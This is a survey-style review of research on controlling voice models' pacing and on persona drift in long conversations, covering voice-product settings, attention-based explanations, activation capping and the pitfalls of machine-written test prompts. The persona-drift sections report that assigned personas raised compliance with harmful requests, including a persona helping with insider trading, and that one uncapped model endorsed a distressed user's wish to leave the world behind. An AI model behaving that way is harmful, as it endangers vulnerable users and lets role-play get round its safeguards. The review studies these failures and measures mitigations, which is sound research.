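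A more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues did not compare any of their rates or positions with those of human callers, although they write that their rules produce behaviour "more aligned with natural speech". The audit therefore cannot show whether 35 or 84 fillers per 1,000 words is closer to how people speak on the telephone. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the rules make average rates easier to set.

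It is also unclear how far the results apply to assistants, because the models were playing customers and were instructed to write disfluently. Wang and colleagues suspect that training discourages disfluency, since developers reward models for fluent text. Models might follow an instruction to give short answers more closely. All three models in the prompt test wrote text for a speech synthesiser, so the test covers the wording of hesitations but not the timing of speech. The models are also no longer the newest, as OpenAI was pairing its voice model with GPT-6 Astra by September 2026.

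### What voice products leave to the prompt

Companies that sell voice models face the same choice between written instructions and settings. Amazon separates the two fairly clearly in Nova 2 Sonic, a speech model from December 2025. The system prompt controls personality and response style, including the length of answers, according to *Voice conversation prompts* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A separate setting with three levels controls how long the model waits after a user stops talking. AWS's *Handling input events with the bidirectional API* recommends the middle level for most conversations and the longest wait for thoughtful or hesitant speakers, while the shortest may cut off people who speak slowly.

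Documentation from Mastra, a software library that supports Nova, lists the three waits as about 1.5, 1.75 and 2 seconds. If those figures are right, the longest wait is only half a second more than the shortest, and a developer cannot use this setting to make a tutor allow five seconds for thought.

Amazon also describes the opposite of gpt-4o-mini's shortfall. If a prompt lists fillers such as "Well" and "You know", Nova 2 Sonic uses them very often, even when the prompt says to include them only at appropriate moments. AWS therefore recommends that developers who want variety provide a sample exchange in the desired style.

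OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice agents, offers two ways to decide when the user has finished speaking. One waits for a length of silence set by the developer, 500 milliseconds in the example in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*. The other uses a classifier to judge from the user's words whether the sentence is complete, and waits longer if it trails off. With the classifier, the developer can choose low, medium or high "eagerness", which changes the maximum wait. Unlike a longer silence threshold, low eagerness need not delay the reply to a finished question.

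GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model that OpenAI released to developers on 10 September 2026, leaves much more to the prompt. The table compares the two.

| Aspect of pacing | Realtime API | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before replying | Length of silence or eagerness setting | Prompt |
| Stopping when the user interrupts | On/off setting | Prompt |
| Speaking rate | Setting for playback speed, prompt for delivery | Prompt and description of the voice |
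| Length of reply | Prompt | Prompt |

OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) explains that the Realtime API's speaking-rate setting plays the finished audio faster or slower but does not change how the model composes its speech. A developer who wants brisk delivery has to ask for it in the prompt.

OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers to remove the commands they used to trigger replies, because the new model decides when to speak. Instructions about pacing and turn-taking go into the prompt, under headings such as "Backchannel policy" and "Interruption policy". The session options in OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* include settings such as the voice and conversation history, but not the length of silence. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) also describes the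 model's turn detection as internal and not configurable.

OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* includes some quite exact sample prompts. The prompt for an encouraging coach aims for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. Another asks for about half the usual speaking speed, with longer syllables instead of long silences. OpenAI illustrates these prompts with recordings but does not report the rates the model actually produced, so developers do not know how often the coach gives far fewer or far more reactions than requested.

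OpenAI warns that instructions to the model "do not provide precise control over when it stops speaking", and that the model may continue briefly after an interruption. Even an instruction to greet the caller does not guarantee that the model will speak. Where silence or exact wording is essential, OpenAI advises developers to control playback in their own software, using rules that act on the audio after the model has produced it.

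OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-learning company Speak found the model interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than earlier turn-based systems. It also reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. These figures compare models, so they show better timing overall but don't measure how much a prompt can change it.

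An outside test also suggests that adjustable settings do not guarantee good timing. Popoca Moran and colleagues at Freight Technologies compared GPT-Live with two cascaded systems, Pipecat and LiveKit, in simulated price negotiations, using default settings and recordings of one speaker. When the recorded caller said "ok" while the agent was talking, Pipecat treated it as consent and registered a deal in 3 of 15 calls. LiveKit did so in 2 of 15 calls, and GPT-Live in none. The numbers are small, and a developer could probably have improved the cascaded systems by adjusting their settings.

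Part of the delay does not depend on prompts or turn-taking settings. In the same test, a caller typically waited 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live's answer. According to the model's own timestamps, it began to answer after 0.8 seconds, and most of the remaining wait was the time the audio took to travel to OpenAI's service and back. An instruction to "respond immediately" could shorten only the 0.8 seconds before the model began to answer.

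In its guide to gpt-realtime-2, a later Realtime model, OpenAI warns that small changes in wording can have large effects on behaviour, and that prompts written for earlier models may need restructuring. In one of the company's examples, replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved how a model handled noisy speech.

Developers can fairly easily measure how often GPT-Live backchannels under a given prompt, because OpenAI lets them download stored calls with the caller and the model on separate audio channels. They could play the same caller recording to the model with and without a backchannel policy in the prompt, then count the short sounds the model makes while the caller is talking. Developers can also restart a stored conversation from where it ended, but the restarted session keeps its original instructions, so each version of the prompt needs a new call.

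## Whether an assigned persona lasts through a long conversation

Most tests of behavioural prompts cover only the first few turns after the instruction. But an AI tutor told to ask questions rather than give answers has to keep doing so for a whole lesson. Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned persona as a conversation goes on. Some researchers also use the term when a model without an assigned persona moves away from its default helpful-assistant manner. Findings about the default manner do not necessarily apply to an assigned persona.

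### Measuring drift without disturbing the conversation

The simplest test is to ask the same question early and late in a conversation and compare the answers. But the question then becomes part of the conversation and may reinforce the persona. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. They then returned to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question and generated a new answer, which left the original conversation unchanged. If the system prompt was "Always reply in French", a short program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

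In 200 such conversations, the open model LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also gradually began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

*SPASM* (2026) describes a similar side call before every turn. The model answers fixed questions about its persona, and the researchers compare its answers with those it gave before the conversation. This shows whether the persona has changed, but not whether it was right to begin with.

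Probe questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can still describe a persona correctly when asked about it directly, while showing less of it in ordinary conversation. A fuller test therefore also has to score ordinary replies.

### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) applied several measures to conversations of 102 rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. It tested seven models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vain hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000.

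In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other half, the user wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The team generated each conversation once, cut it off at ten points from start to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut, so harder questions later on can't explain a fall in scores.

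An LLM judge rated every reply in the conversations for style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character. In the goal-directed conversations, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds, probably because almost every interview question brings the model back to the character.

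The test questions included a personality inventory, which measures five broad traits such as extraversion. As the conversations went on, the models' scores moved away from the character's known profile and towards those of the same model without a persona. The team also measured how often the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. On requests specific to the character, this win rate fell in both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them.

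As the models lost the character, they returned to their usual behaviour rather than becoming erratic. Software that searches for distinctive word patterns picked out "Magnificent" in Gaston's early replies, for example, and "As an AI" in replies without a persona. After the full conversations, it found 41 per cent fewer patterns that distinguished the two sets of replies. The persona description stayed in the models' input throughout, since even the longest conversation was well within the limit. Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant in the largest.

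For some purposes, the return to default behaviour is an improvement. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one, but they refused more of these requests as the persona faded. In most rounds, they also followed formatting constraints less accurately than models without a persona. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that a tutor meant to ask questions could drift back into giving direct explanations.

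The tests used only fictional characters, so any claim about how long a tutor persona would last is a prediction. A patient teacher is much closer to a chatbot's default manner than Gaston is, so that persona might last longer, or it might fade without anyone noticing.

### Speaking style fades within four turns

The same thing happens to pacing. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) asked five speech models to keep one emotion, accent, volume or speed throughout a conversation. Each model then gave four replies to a user simulator on each of 100 topics. For speed, software compared each reply with the same model's neutral reading of the same words. When a model was told to speak slowly, its reply passed if it was slower by any amount, so the test measures the direction of the change but not its size.

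The table shows the average drop in pass rate, in percentage points, from the first turn to turns two through four. The last column shows the drop when the researchers asked the model to restate the instruction before each later reply.

| Model | Instruction | Average drop | Drop when restating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Slow | 20.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | Slow | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini Live | Slow | 0.7 | 0.7 |
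| Gemini Live | Fast | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Slow | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Fast | 27.0 | 29.0 |

The fifth model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could not control its speaking speed even in the first turn. Emotion sometimes faded much faster than speed, with GPT-4o mini dropping an average of 65.3 points for a sad voice.

When asked, GPT-4o mini always correctly restated the instruction to speak slowly, although it had partly stopped following it. Restating the instruction helped the OpenAI models most. Step-Audio 2 mini often restated it wrongly and gained little or nothing.

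Lin and colleagues put the instructions in the user's first message because most of the models followed them less well in the system prompt. Speed instructions in the system prompt did about as well as chance, even in the first turn. This is a problem for developers, who usually control only the system prompt. All five models are older than GPT-Live-1, so newer models may do better.

### Why the persona fades

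One explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so every new message competes with the prompt for a share. If the prompt has s tokens and the whole sequence has t, the prompt's share π is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

If all the weights were equal, π would be s/t, so a 100-token prompt would have a share of 10 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 1 per cent after 10,000.

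The measured shares do fall, but less smoothly. Li and colleagues examined part of a small LLaMA model and found that the prompt's share stayed nearly constant within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. Lin and colleagues found that in Step-Audio 2 mini, the share for an instruction to speak slowly fell from 8.55 per cent in the first reply to 0.59 per cent in the fourth.

These measurements show only that attention and obedience fall together. Li and colleagues therefore also artificially raised the prompt's share of attention, π, by replacing it with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. With this change, the model followed its prompt better, but its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell as the adjustment became stronger. The experiment supports the view that attention affects obedience, but it doesn't prove that the natural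 decline in attention causes drift, because extra attention might strengthen any instruction, even one that hadn't lost attention.

When Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens, personas still faded more in the goal-directed ones than in the interviews, so length can't be the whole explanation either.

A second explanation is that training has given the model a strong default character, which returns when nothing in the recent conversation supports the persona. This would explain the return to default behaviour over 102 rounds. It would also explain why happy and neutral voices and North American accents hardly faded in the speech results, since most of the models spoke that way when nobody had specified an emotion or accent.

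Ko and Geiping (2026) add less direct support in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model's final replies formed a cluster distinct from the other models' clusters, whether the copies had opposing roles or a neutral one. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's usual style, though some moved much more than others. Drift in a conversation between two chatbots may therefore come partly from the partner.

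The clearest view of the default character comes from a software fault in a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the surrounding software, which sent the persona only on the first turn of each session. On later turns, the conversation history remained, but the system prompt no longer mentioned Paul.

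In a reconstruction, the agent received between 1 and 15 automated status checks before a message from a person. It never broke character in 20 sessions where the system prompt included the persona on every turn, but it did in 37 of 40 sessions where the persona was included only on the first turn, sometimes after a single status check. When a conversation with many references to the persona replaced the status checks, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions, even without the persona in its system prompt.

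The two explanations are therefore compatible. The prompt and the recent conversation both support the persona, and the default character returns when both are weak. The experiment used only one model, and because it removed the persona completely, it does not show how quickly a persona fades when the prompt stays in place. Still, it gives developers a reason to check that their software sends the persona on every turn before they blame the model.

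### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They started with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five differently worded prompts. An LLM judge removed answers that did not fit the role, and the team averaged the model's activations over the rest. They did the same for answers in the model's default manner and, as in activation steering, subtracted one average from the other:

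axis = average for the default assistant − average across all the roles

A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default character. Consultants, reviewers and tutors are near the assistant end, and bards and ghosts are near the other end. The axis closely matches the direction in which the roles differ most, and this direction is very similar in all three models.

The team then tracked the models' positions in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as if in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature.

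The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but it barely predicted the change from the previous turn. Much of this drift may therefore depend on the current topic rather than build up as the conversation gets longer, in which case changing the subject could undo it.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, then:

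h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model's position, h·v, is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

The team tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that use an assigned persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the uncapped Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

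The models in the drift conversations had no system prompt, so these results concern the default character, though some probably carry over to assigned personas. In one example, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen away from its default character, and requests for practical explanations moved it back, until it refused a further harmful request about half the time. This matches the faster loss of character in the goal-directed conversations of *Persistent Personas?*, although it is a single case.

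The remedy is less suited to assigned personas, because capping pulls a model towards its default. It would probably do little harm to a patient teacher, which is already close to that default, but it could weaken a bard or a villain. A small push in the opposite direction made models more likely to take on a role completely, for example by claiming to be a human economist born in São Paulo. A larger push made some of them speak in a mystical style. These were answers to single questions, so it is unclear whether such a push would maintain a persona for a whole lesson.

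### Which reminders help

Developers who can't change a model's activations can still remind it of its persona. Li and colleagues had found that repeating the system prompt reduced drift. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues compared reminders that differed in timing and content, using 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who told a friend about the school day.

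After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student's latest messages on a clinical scale of ADHD symptoms from 0 to 54. The software then added one of three texts to the model's input, for the next reply only:

- A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt.
- The full persona description.
- An instruction, newly written by another model, about the particular symptoms that had become too weak or too strong.

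It added the first two either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting level. It added the specific instructions only when the score had moved that far. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating, when a reminder could first have an effect.

| Text added | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
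|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The content of the reminder mattered more than its timing. Repeating the full persona worked modestly better than the short reminder. Reminding the model only after it drifted was not significantly better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule, even though it typically led to four or five reminders instead of three.

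The specific instructions helped most by far, but the figure of 87 per cent overstates their benefit because it leaves out the early decline, which no reminder could prevent. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions and 19.9 without any reminder, a loss about 61 per cent smaller. Some of the gain may also come from tailoring the instructions to the test, since the model that wrote them saw the judges' ratings for each symptom on the scale, and the same judges and scale then measured the result. An independent measure of the persona would show how much.

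The other reminders helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule with the full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when a reminder came between them, and fell by 5.2 when none did. Part of that difference comes from the steep early decline, but a single reminder halfway through a lesson would probably not be enough. Some of the overall decline may also be natural, since a real student could mention fewer symptoms once the conversation had moved on from the classroom.

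### What simulated users leave unknown

In nearly all of these conversations, a language model or a fixed list of questions took the place of the user. *Persistent Personas?* took its practical requests from real people but combined requests from separate conversations, so a question about a Christmas dessert could come before one about whether the earth is flat. A person in a tutoring session would usually stay on one subject and react to the tutor's last answer.

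*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the main exception. The researchers collected 57 long sessions, mostly of programming, from 29 volunteers. They copied each session at several points and asked the model unrelated questions in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of real work it might choose Python. The researchers compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

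Seventeen of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their default manner on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Inserting one short exchange restored the default manner in nearly all the models tested, although control exchanges suggest that almost any such interruption may help.

Ding and colleagues studied models' default manner, not an assigned persona. They also compared 23 models on a single session recorded with Claude Code, so most of the models were continuing a conversation that another model had written. It remains unknown how long an assigned persona lasts with real users, or how much drift they would notice.

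It is also unclear how well users could correct drift themselves. A student who notices that the tutor has started giving answers can object, which would act as a reminder. When Paul's user contradicted the agent's claim that it could not message him, the agent began to respond normally again. Fraile Navarro repeated that correction in the 37 sessions that had gone wrong, and ordinary conversation resumed in only 13. In later sessions that seemed to have recovered, he asked the agent who was speaking, and it answered as Paul in only 1 of 18.

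## Why prompts written by language models can make control look better than it is

Many of the tests described so far relied on synthetic prompts, which can raise a score without any improvement in control. A prompt may reveal what the model has to predict, describe something the model would have done anyway, or repeat the wording of the training data. If a language model also does the scoring, it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

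Züfle and colleagues directly observed one of these problems, a shortcut in the prompts for their speech model F-Actor. For most other tests of persona and pacing, the problems are plausible but unmeasured, and the best evidence for them comes from work on article writing, web search, reading tests, robot control and translation.

### Prompts that describe the answer

Leakage occurs when a test's input contains information about the correct answer that would not be available in real use. A prompt written from a recording leaks such information if researchers score a model on how well it predicts the same recording.

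Suppose a predictor must judge whether each pause will end in a shift to the other speaker or a hold. In half of the test segments, 80 per cent of pauses end in a shift, and in the other half only 20 per cent do. A language model uses the timings to write a prompt for each segment, "takes turns often" for the first half and "seldom takes turns" for the second. The predictor could then ignore the audio and follow the prompt. The table shows what would happen with 100 pauses in each half.

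| Prompt | Prediction | Shifts | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Takes turns often" | Always a shift | 80, all correct | 20, all wrong |
| "Seldom takes turns" | Always a hold | 20, all wrong | 80, all correct |

The predictor gets 80 of the 100 shifts right and 80 of the 100 holds:

balanced accuracy = (80/100 + 80/100) ÷ 2 = 80 per cent

Without the prompt, a predictor that ignores the audio scores 50 per cent. The prompt adds 30 points without controlling anyone's behaviour, because it only summarises the answers.

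The Kyoto test of turn-taking prediction has the same structure, because GPT-4.1 wrote each prompt from the timings of the same segment used for scoring. When the turn-taking model is five seconds into a 20-second segment, its prompt already reflects the next fifteen. Inoue and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to consider the length of silences, which is close to what the turn-taking model has to predict.

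Fairly modest leakage could produce the prompted model's whole 2.6-point gain in accuracy. If the audio and the prompt give independent evidence about each pause, and the audio evidence for shifts and holds follows two overlapping bell curves, then a split of about 68 and 32 per cent between the two kinds of segment, instead of 80 and 20, would be enough. Inoue and colleagues do not report how much the share of shifts varied between segments, so this calculation cannot establish how much of the gain came from leakage.

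Some of the gain may be genuine. Some people habitually reply quickly, and a prompt that captured this habit would also help predict their other conversations. Researchers could separate habit from leakage by scoring each segment with prompts written from another segment by the same speaker. Inoue and colleagues do not report this test.

In the worked example, let q be the probability that the speaker's other segment is of the same kind as the one being scored. A predictor that follows the borrowed prompt would then score:

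balanced accuracy = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

If q is 0.5, one segment gives no information about the other, and the score falls to 50 per cent. If q is 0.7, the score is 62 per cent, so 12 of the original 30 points above 50 per cent reflect a lasting habit and the other 18 come from leakage. It is better to borrow the segment from a different conversation, because neighbouring segments may share a topic and a partner. Researchers would also have to replace both participants' prompts, since both were written from the same pauses.

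Leakage is mainly a problem for the test score. Descriptions of finished conversations are reasonable training material, because they pair words with timing. Leakage also cannot explain the single demonstration in which Inoue and colleagues swapped two prompts, because it showed only that the predictions changed, whether or not they were accurate.

The effect also depends on what the judge compares the speech with. *InstructTTSEval* (2025) tests whether speech synthesisers follow instructions about style. Gemini described recorded speech, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into instructions, sometimes leaving out features such as pitch or speed. If a judge compares the new speech with the instruction rather than the recording, there is no hidden answer for the instruction to reveal. But the instruction still describes speech someone has already produced, so such a test is less likely to include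 the awkward or contradictory requests that users make.

### Requests that are easy to satisfy

Even when the prompt gives away no hidden answer, it may be too easy to follow. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in article writing. In the usual method, a language model reads an existing article and lists constraints that could have produced it. One news article named the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser of a protest. Although instructed to avoid proper nouns, the model named the association in its constraint, so a second model could satisfy the constraint by repeating the name.

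To obtain more general constraints, the team had GPT-4.1 Mini list what two similar articles had in common. The constraint about the organiser then required only "student government or community groups". The team also made easy constraints harder by having GPT-4.1 Mini write an article from the main task alone and then replace any constraints that the article happened to meet.

Each version of the test had 25 news-writing tasks with 39 constraints each, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the finished articles met them. For three of the versions, two experts compared the constraints with ones written by paid online workers and chose the more natural set. The table shows the share of constraints met and the experts' preferences, excluding ties.

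| Constraints drawn from | Easy ones hardened | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3 8B | Experts preferred human / machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | No | 89.7% | 50.7% | 59% / 36% |
| Two articles | No | 95.1% | 57.9% | 40% / 46% |
| One article | Yes | 77.5% | 38.2% | – |
| Two articles | Yes | 78.2% | 38.1% | 41% / 48% |

The experts rated constraints from a single article as less natural than human ones, and constraints from two articles as slightly more natural. These ratings are rough because the experts agreed with each other in only 60 per cent of cases.

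The scores are not evidence that copying made the constraints easy. Using more general constraints, with no other change, raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 89.7 to 95.1 per cent, although standard errors of up to 4.8 points leave some doubt about the size of the rise. The paper's abstract highlights a fall from 90 to 78 per cent, but that comparison changes both the source of the constraints and their difficulty. Once the team had made the easy constraints harder, constraints from one article and from two gave almost the same score, so the added difficulty explains the fall.

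General constraints probably scored higher because many of them ask for what a model does anyway. The articles that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote without seeing any constraints met 53 to 61 per cent of those drawn from two texts, depending on whether the task was news, a story or a blog. They met only 19 to 30 per cent of those drawn from one. For news, the figures were 53.4 and 23.4 per cent. Subtracting them from GPT-5 Mini's scores gives a rough prompt effect, since a different model wrote the unprompted articles:

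one article: 89.7 − 23.4 = 66.3 points

two articles: 95.1 − 53.4 = 41.7 points

So the constraints with the higher score had the smaller effect. A vague behavioural prompt such as "be friendly and clear" could easily produce the same pattern.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for constraints that a model had met only superficially. They shortened each article to a quarter of its length and had the judge check it again. GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 89.7 to 48.4 per cent for constraints from one article, and from 95.1 to 65.7 per cent for those from two. Much of this drop may be due to the lack of space. In a separate test with hardened constraints from one article, GPT-5 Mini met 37.1 per cent of them when it wrote a short article directly, not much more than the 29.3 per cent still met in a summary of a longer one.

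A conversational system can also follow an instruction only superficially. A tutor that says "take your time" and then hurries through the explanation might satisfy a judge looking for signs of patience.

### Knowledge that a user would not have

A model that writes prompts may have more information than the user it is supposed to represent, even without a recording or transcript.

Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, measured this in web search using 100 tasks, each with a short story about why somebody needs the information. Crowd workers had written queries after reading only the story, and eight language models wrote another 77,004. In one story, a friend who visited Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak is worried about their health. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion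 disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which contains terms a searcher would more likely learn from the results.

The team's software flagged a concept as possible answer-side knowledge if it was prominent in relevant documents but appeared in neither the story nor any human query for the task. Excluding generic words, it flagged 7.4 per cent of the concepts in machine-written queries. That average covers five conditions, including two in which the team deliberately gave the models material from the documents. In the other three, the share was between 5.6 and 6.8 per cent.

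Human annotators checked 220 of the flagged concepts and decided that 45.5 per cent would have required research. Most of the rest were things that a searcher could know but would probably not put in a first query. Concepts that a user would clearly not know may therefore make up only about 3 per cent of all concepts.

Deleting the flagged concepts from a query lowered the quality of the results more than deleting the same number of other words. Across the whole evaluation, however, their frequency explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores once the team had accounted for prompt type and query length.

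Machine-written queries made search engines look worse than human queries did on one measure and better on another. On a standard measure of ranking quality, human queries averaged 0.203 and machine-written ones between 0.140 and 0.182. The machine-written queries retrieved more documents that nobody had rated for relevance, and those documents earn no credit on this measure. On a measure designed to tolerate missing ratings, the machine-written queries scored 0.192 to 0.244, compared with 0.169 for human queries.

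Instructions to avoid unsupported concepts reduced the share of queries with at least one flagged concept only from 33.5 to 20.7 per cent. Filtering the queries afterwards worked much better. With several hundred candidates per task, the software could choose a query with no flagged concept in 99 of the 100 tasks, and five candidates were enough for 95 per cent of them. The chosen queries gave slightly worse search results than randomly chosen ones (0.157 compared with 0.176), but the score rose to 0.174 when the software also required vocabulary that people commonly used.

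The filter works only because the researchers had dozens of human queries for each task and could see which concepts nobody had used. Anyone filtering synthetic pacing prompts the same way would first need a large collection of requests from people.

### A shortcut in F-Actor's prompts

A prompt can also give away the requested behaviour through a detail unrelated to the instruction. Each of F-Actor's prompts contains a short story about the conversation and a separate line that states whether the system should speak first. In about 85 per cent of the stories, the first person named also started the dialogue. Züfle and colleagues found that early versions of the model relied on the story and ignored the explicit instruction.

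A model that used only this cue would choose the right starter about 85 per cent of the time and would seem to follow the instruction well. But if a developer changed the instruction but not the story, the same person would still start.

Züfle and colleagues had language models rewrite the stories from the system's point of view, replacing its name with "you". They told the models to preserve each story's events and flow, so a story that opens with "You" might still hint that the system should start. That hint was right only about 85 per cent of the time, so it cannot explain how the finished model chose the right starter in 99.8 per cent of conversations. A more direct check would be to make the story and the instruction disagree in half of the test prompts.

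F-Actor is the clearest case of researchers catching a synthetic prompt that distorted the control they were trying to build. They could detect the problem because the instruction was explicit and the correct behaviour was easy to check. A similar cue in prompts for "calm" or "patient" would be much harder to notice. For example, if the training prompts for slow speakers also happened to mention older people, a model could learn to slow down for any elderly character.

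### The same wording in training and testing

F-Actor's training and test prompts use the same template, and GPT-4.1 wrote both sets for the Kyoto model. High scores could therefore depend on phrasing that users would not use. Neither team appears to have tested casual paraphrases of its pacing instructions. In other fields, unfamiliar wording reduces a model's successes by anywhere from almost nothing to a large share.

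Rewording causes some of the largest losses in robots that follow written instructions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) includes a set of tasks in which the robot can learn what to do only from the instruction. Rewording the instructions lowered one model's success rate by 36.8 percentage points. After further training with paraphrased instructions, the loss was 4.0 points, which could be due to chance. A control model given further training without paraphrases still lost 43.6 points, so the improvement came from the varied wording rather than the extra training.

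In a related set of tasks, human judgements of whether a paraphrase meant the same as the original did not predict how much the paraphrase lowered the success rate, so developers cannot identify risky phrasings just by reading them. The study also gave robots instructions for the wrong task. Every model then failed every time in the tasks that depended on the instruction, which confirmed that the models were using it. A similar check would be easy to run on pacing prompts.

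A second robot study found a smaller effect. The training data for *CoTinyVLA* (2026) contained only 40 base instructions, plus 20 paraphrases of each. Without the paraphrases, performance on reworded instructions fell by 12.3 points, while performance under six types of change unrelated to language stayed the same.

By contrast, wording the instruction in ways not seen during training hardly affected the small text models in *VWEN* (2026), which were trained to paraphrase Vietnamese sentences. Scores fell by at most 0.06, and the ranking of the training methods did not change.

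Part of the difference may come from the strength of the model. Of three robot models in the paraphrase study, the weakest did worse the more a phrase differed from its training instruction, while another showed no such pattern. F-Actor is a small model trained on one rigid template, so it might also do worse when instructions are rephrased. The Kyoto model's sentence embeddings may protect it somewhat. Both are guesses until somebody tests the models with other phrasings.

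Some developers rewrite users' prompts instead of changing the model. *Wan* (2025), a technical report on a video-generation model, describes a mismatch between the training captions and the prompts that users write. To reduce it, the developers have a language model rewrite each user's prompt in the style of the captions.

A voice product could have a language model rewrite users' behavioural prompts, and tests on machine-written prompts would then be closer to real use. But the developer would have to check that the rewriting preserved what the user wanted. For example, the model could turn "Hang on, let me think" into a standing instruction to speak slowly, when the user wanted only a moment's silence.

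### Tests that look valid but are easier

Reading synthetic prompts may not reveal that they are too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. Sixteen language-technology researchers compared samples with the human-written originals and often preferred the machine-written questions and edits because these followed the guidelines more closely.

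Most of the language models tested nevertheless scored higher on the machine-written versions. On the questions about quantities, five models' scores rose by 17 to 24 points. Part of this rise may be due to the choice of sample, because scores on the human-written version were unusually low. On the questions about negation, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 14 points. The models' ranking also changed. Llama-3.3 was the best of the five at answering complete sets of related human-written questions about negation, but the worst on the machine-written sets.

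Inoue and colleagues plan to check whether the Kyoto prompts are appropriate. Even if people agree that each generated prompt suits its recording, the prompts could still be easier to follow than real requests. Having people write the prompts does not solve this problem by itself. Gill and colleagues point out that paid workers often reuse the same patterns to save time, which can also give models shortcuts.

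Machine-written tests can also work fairly well. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared human-written questions with ones that language models generated from documents. When Llama-4-Maverick wrote the questions, the tested models ranked in nearly the same order as on the human-written ones, with a correlation of 0.923. When gpt-4.1-mini wrote them, the correlation was 0.742 and the test overstated the models' ability. In one case its questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100 per cent.

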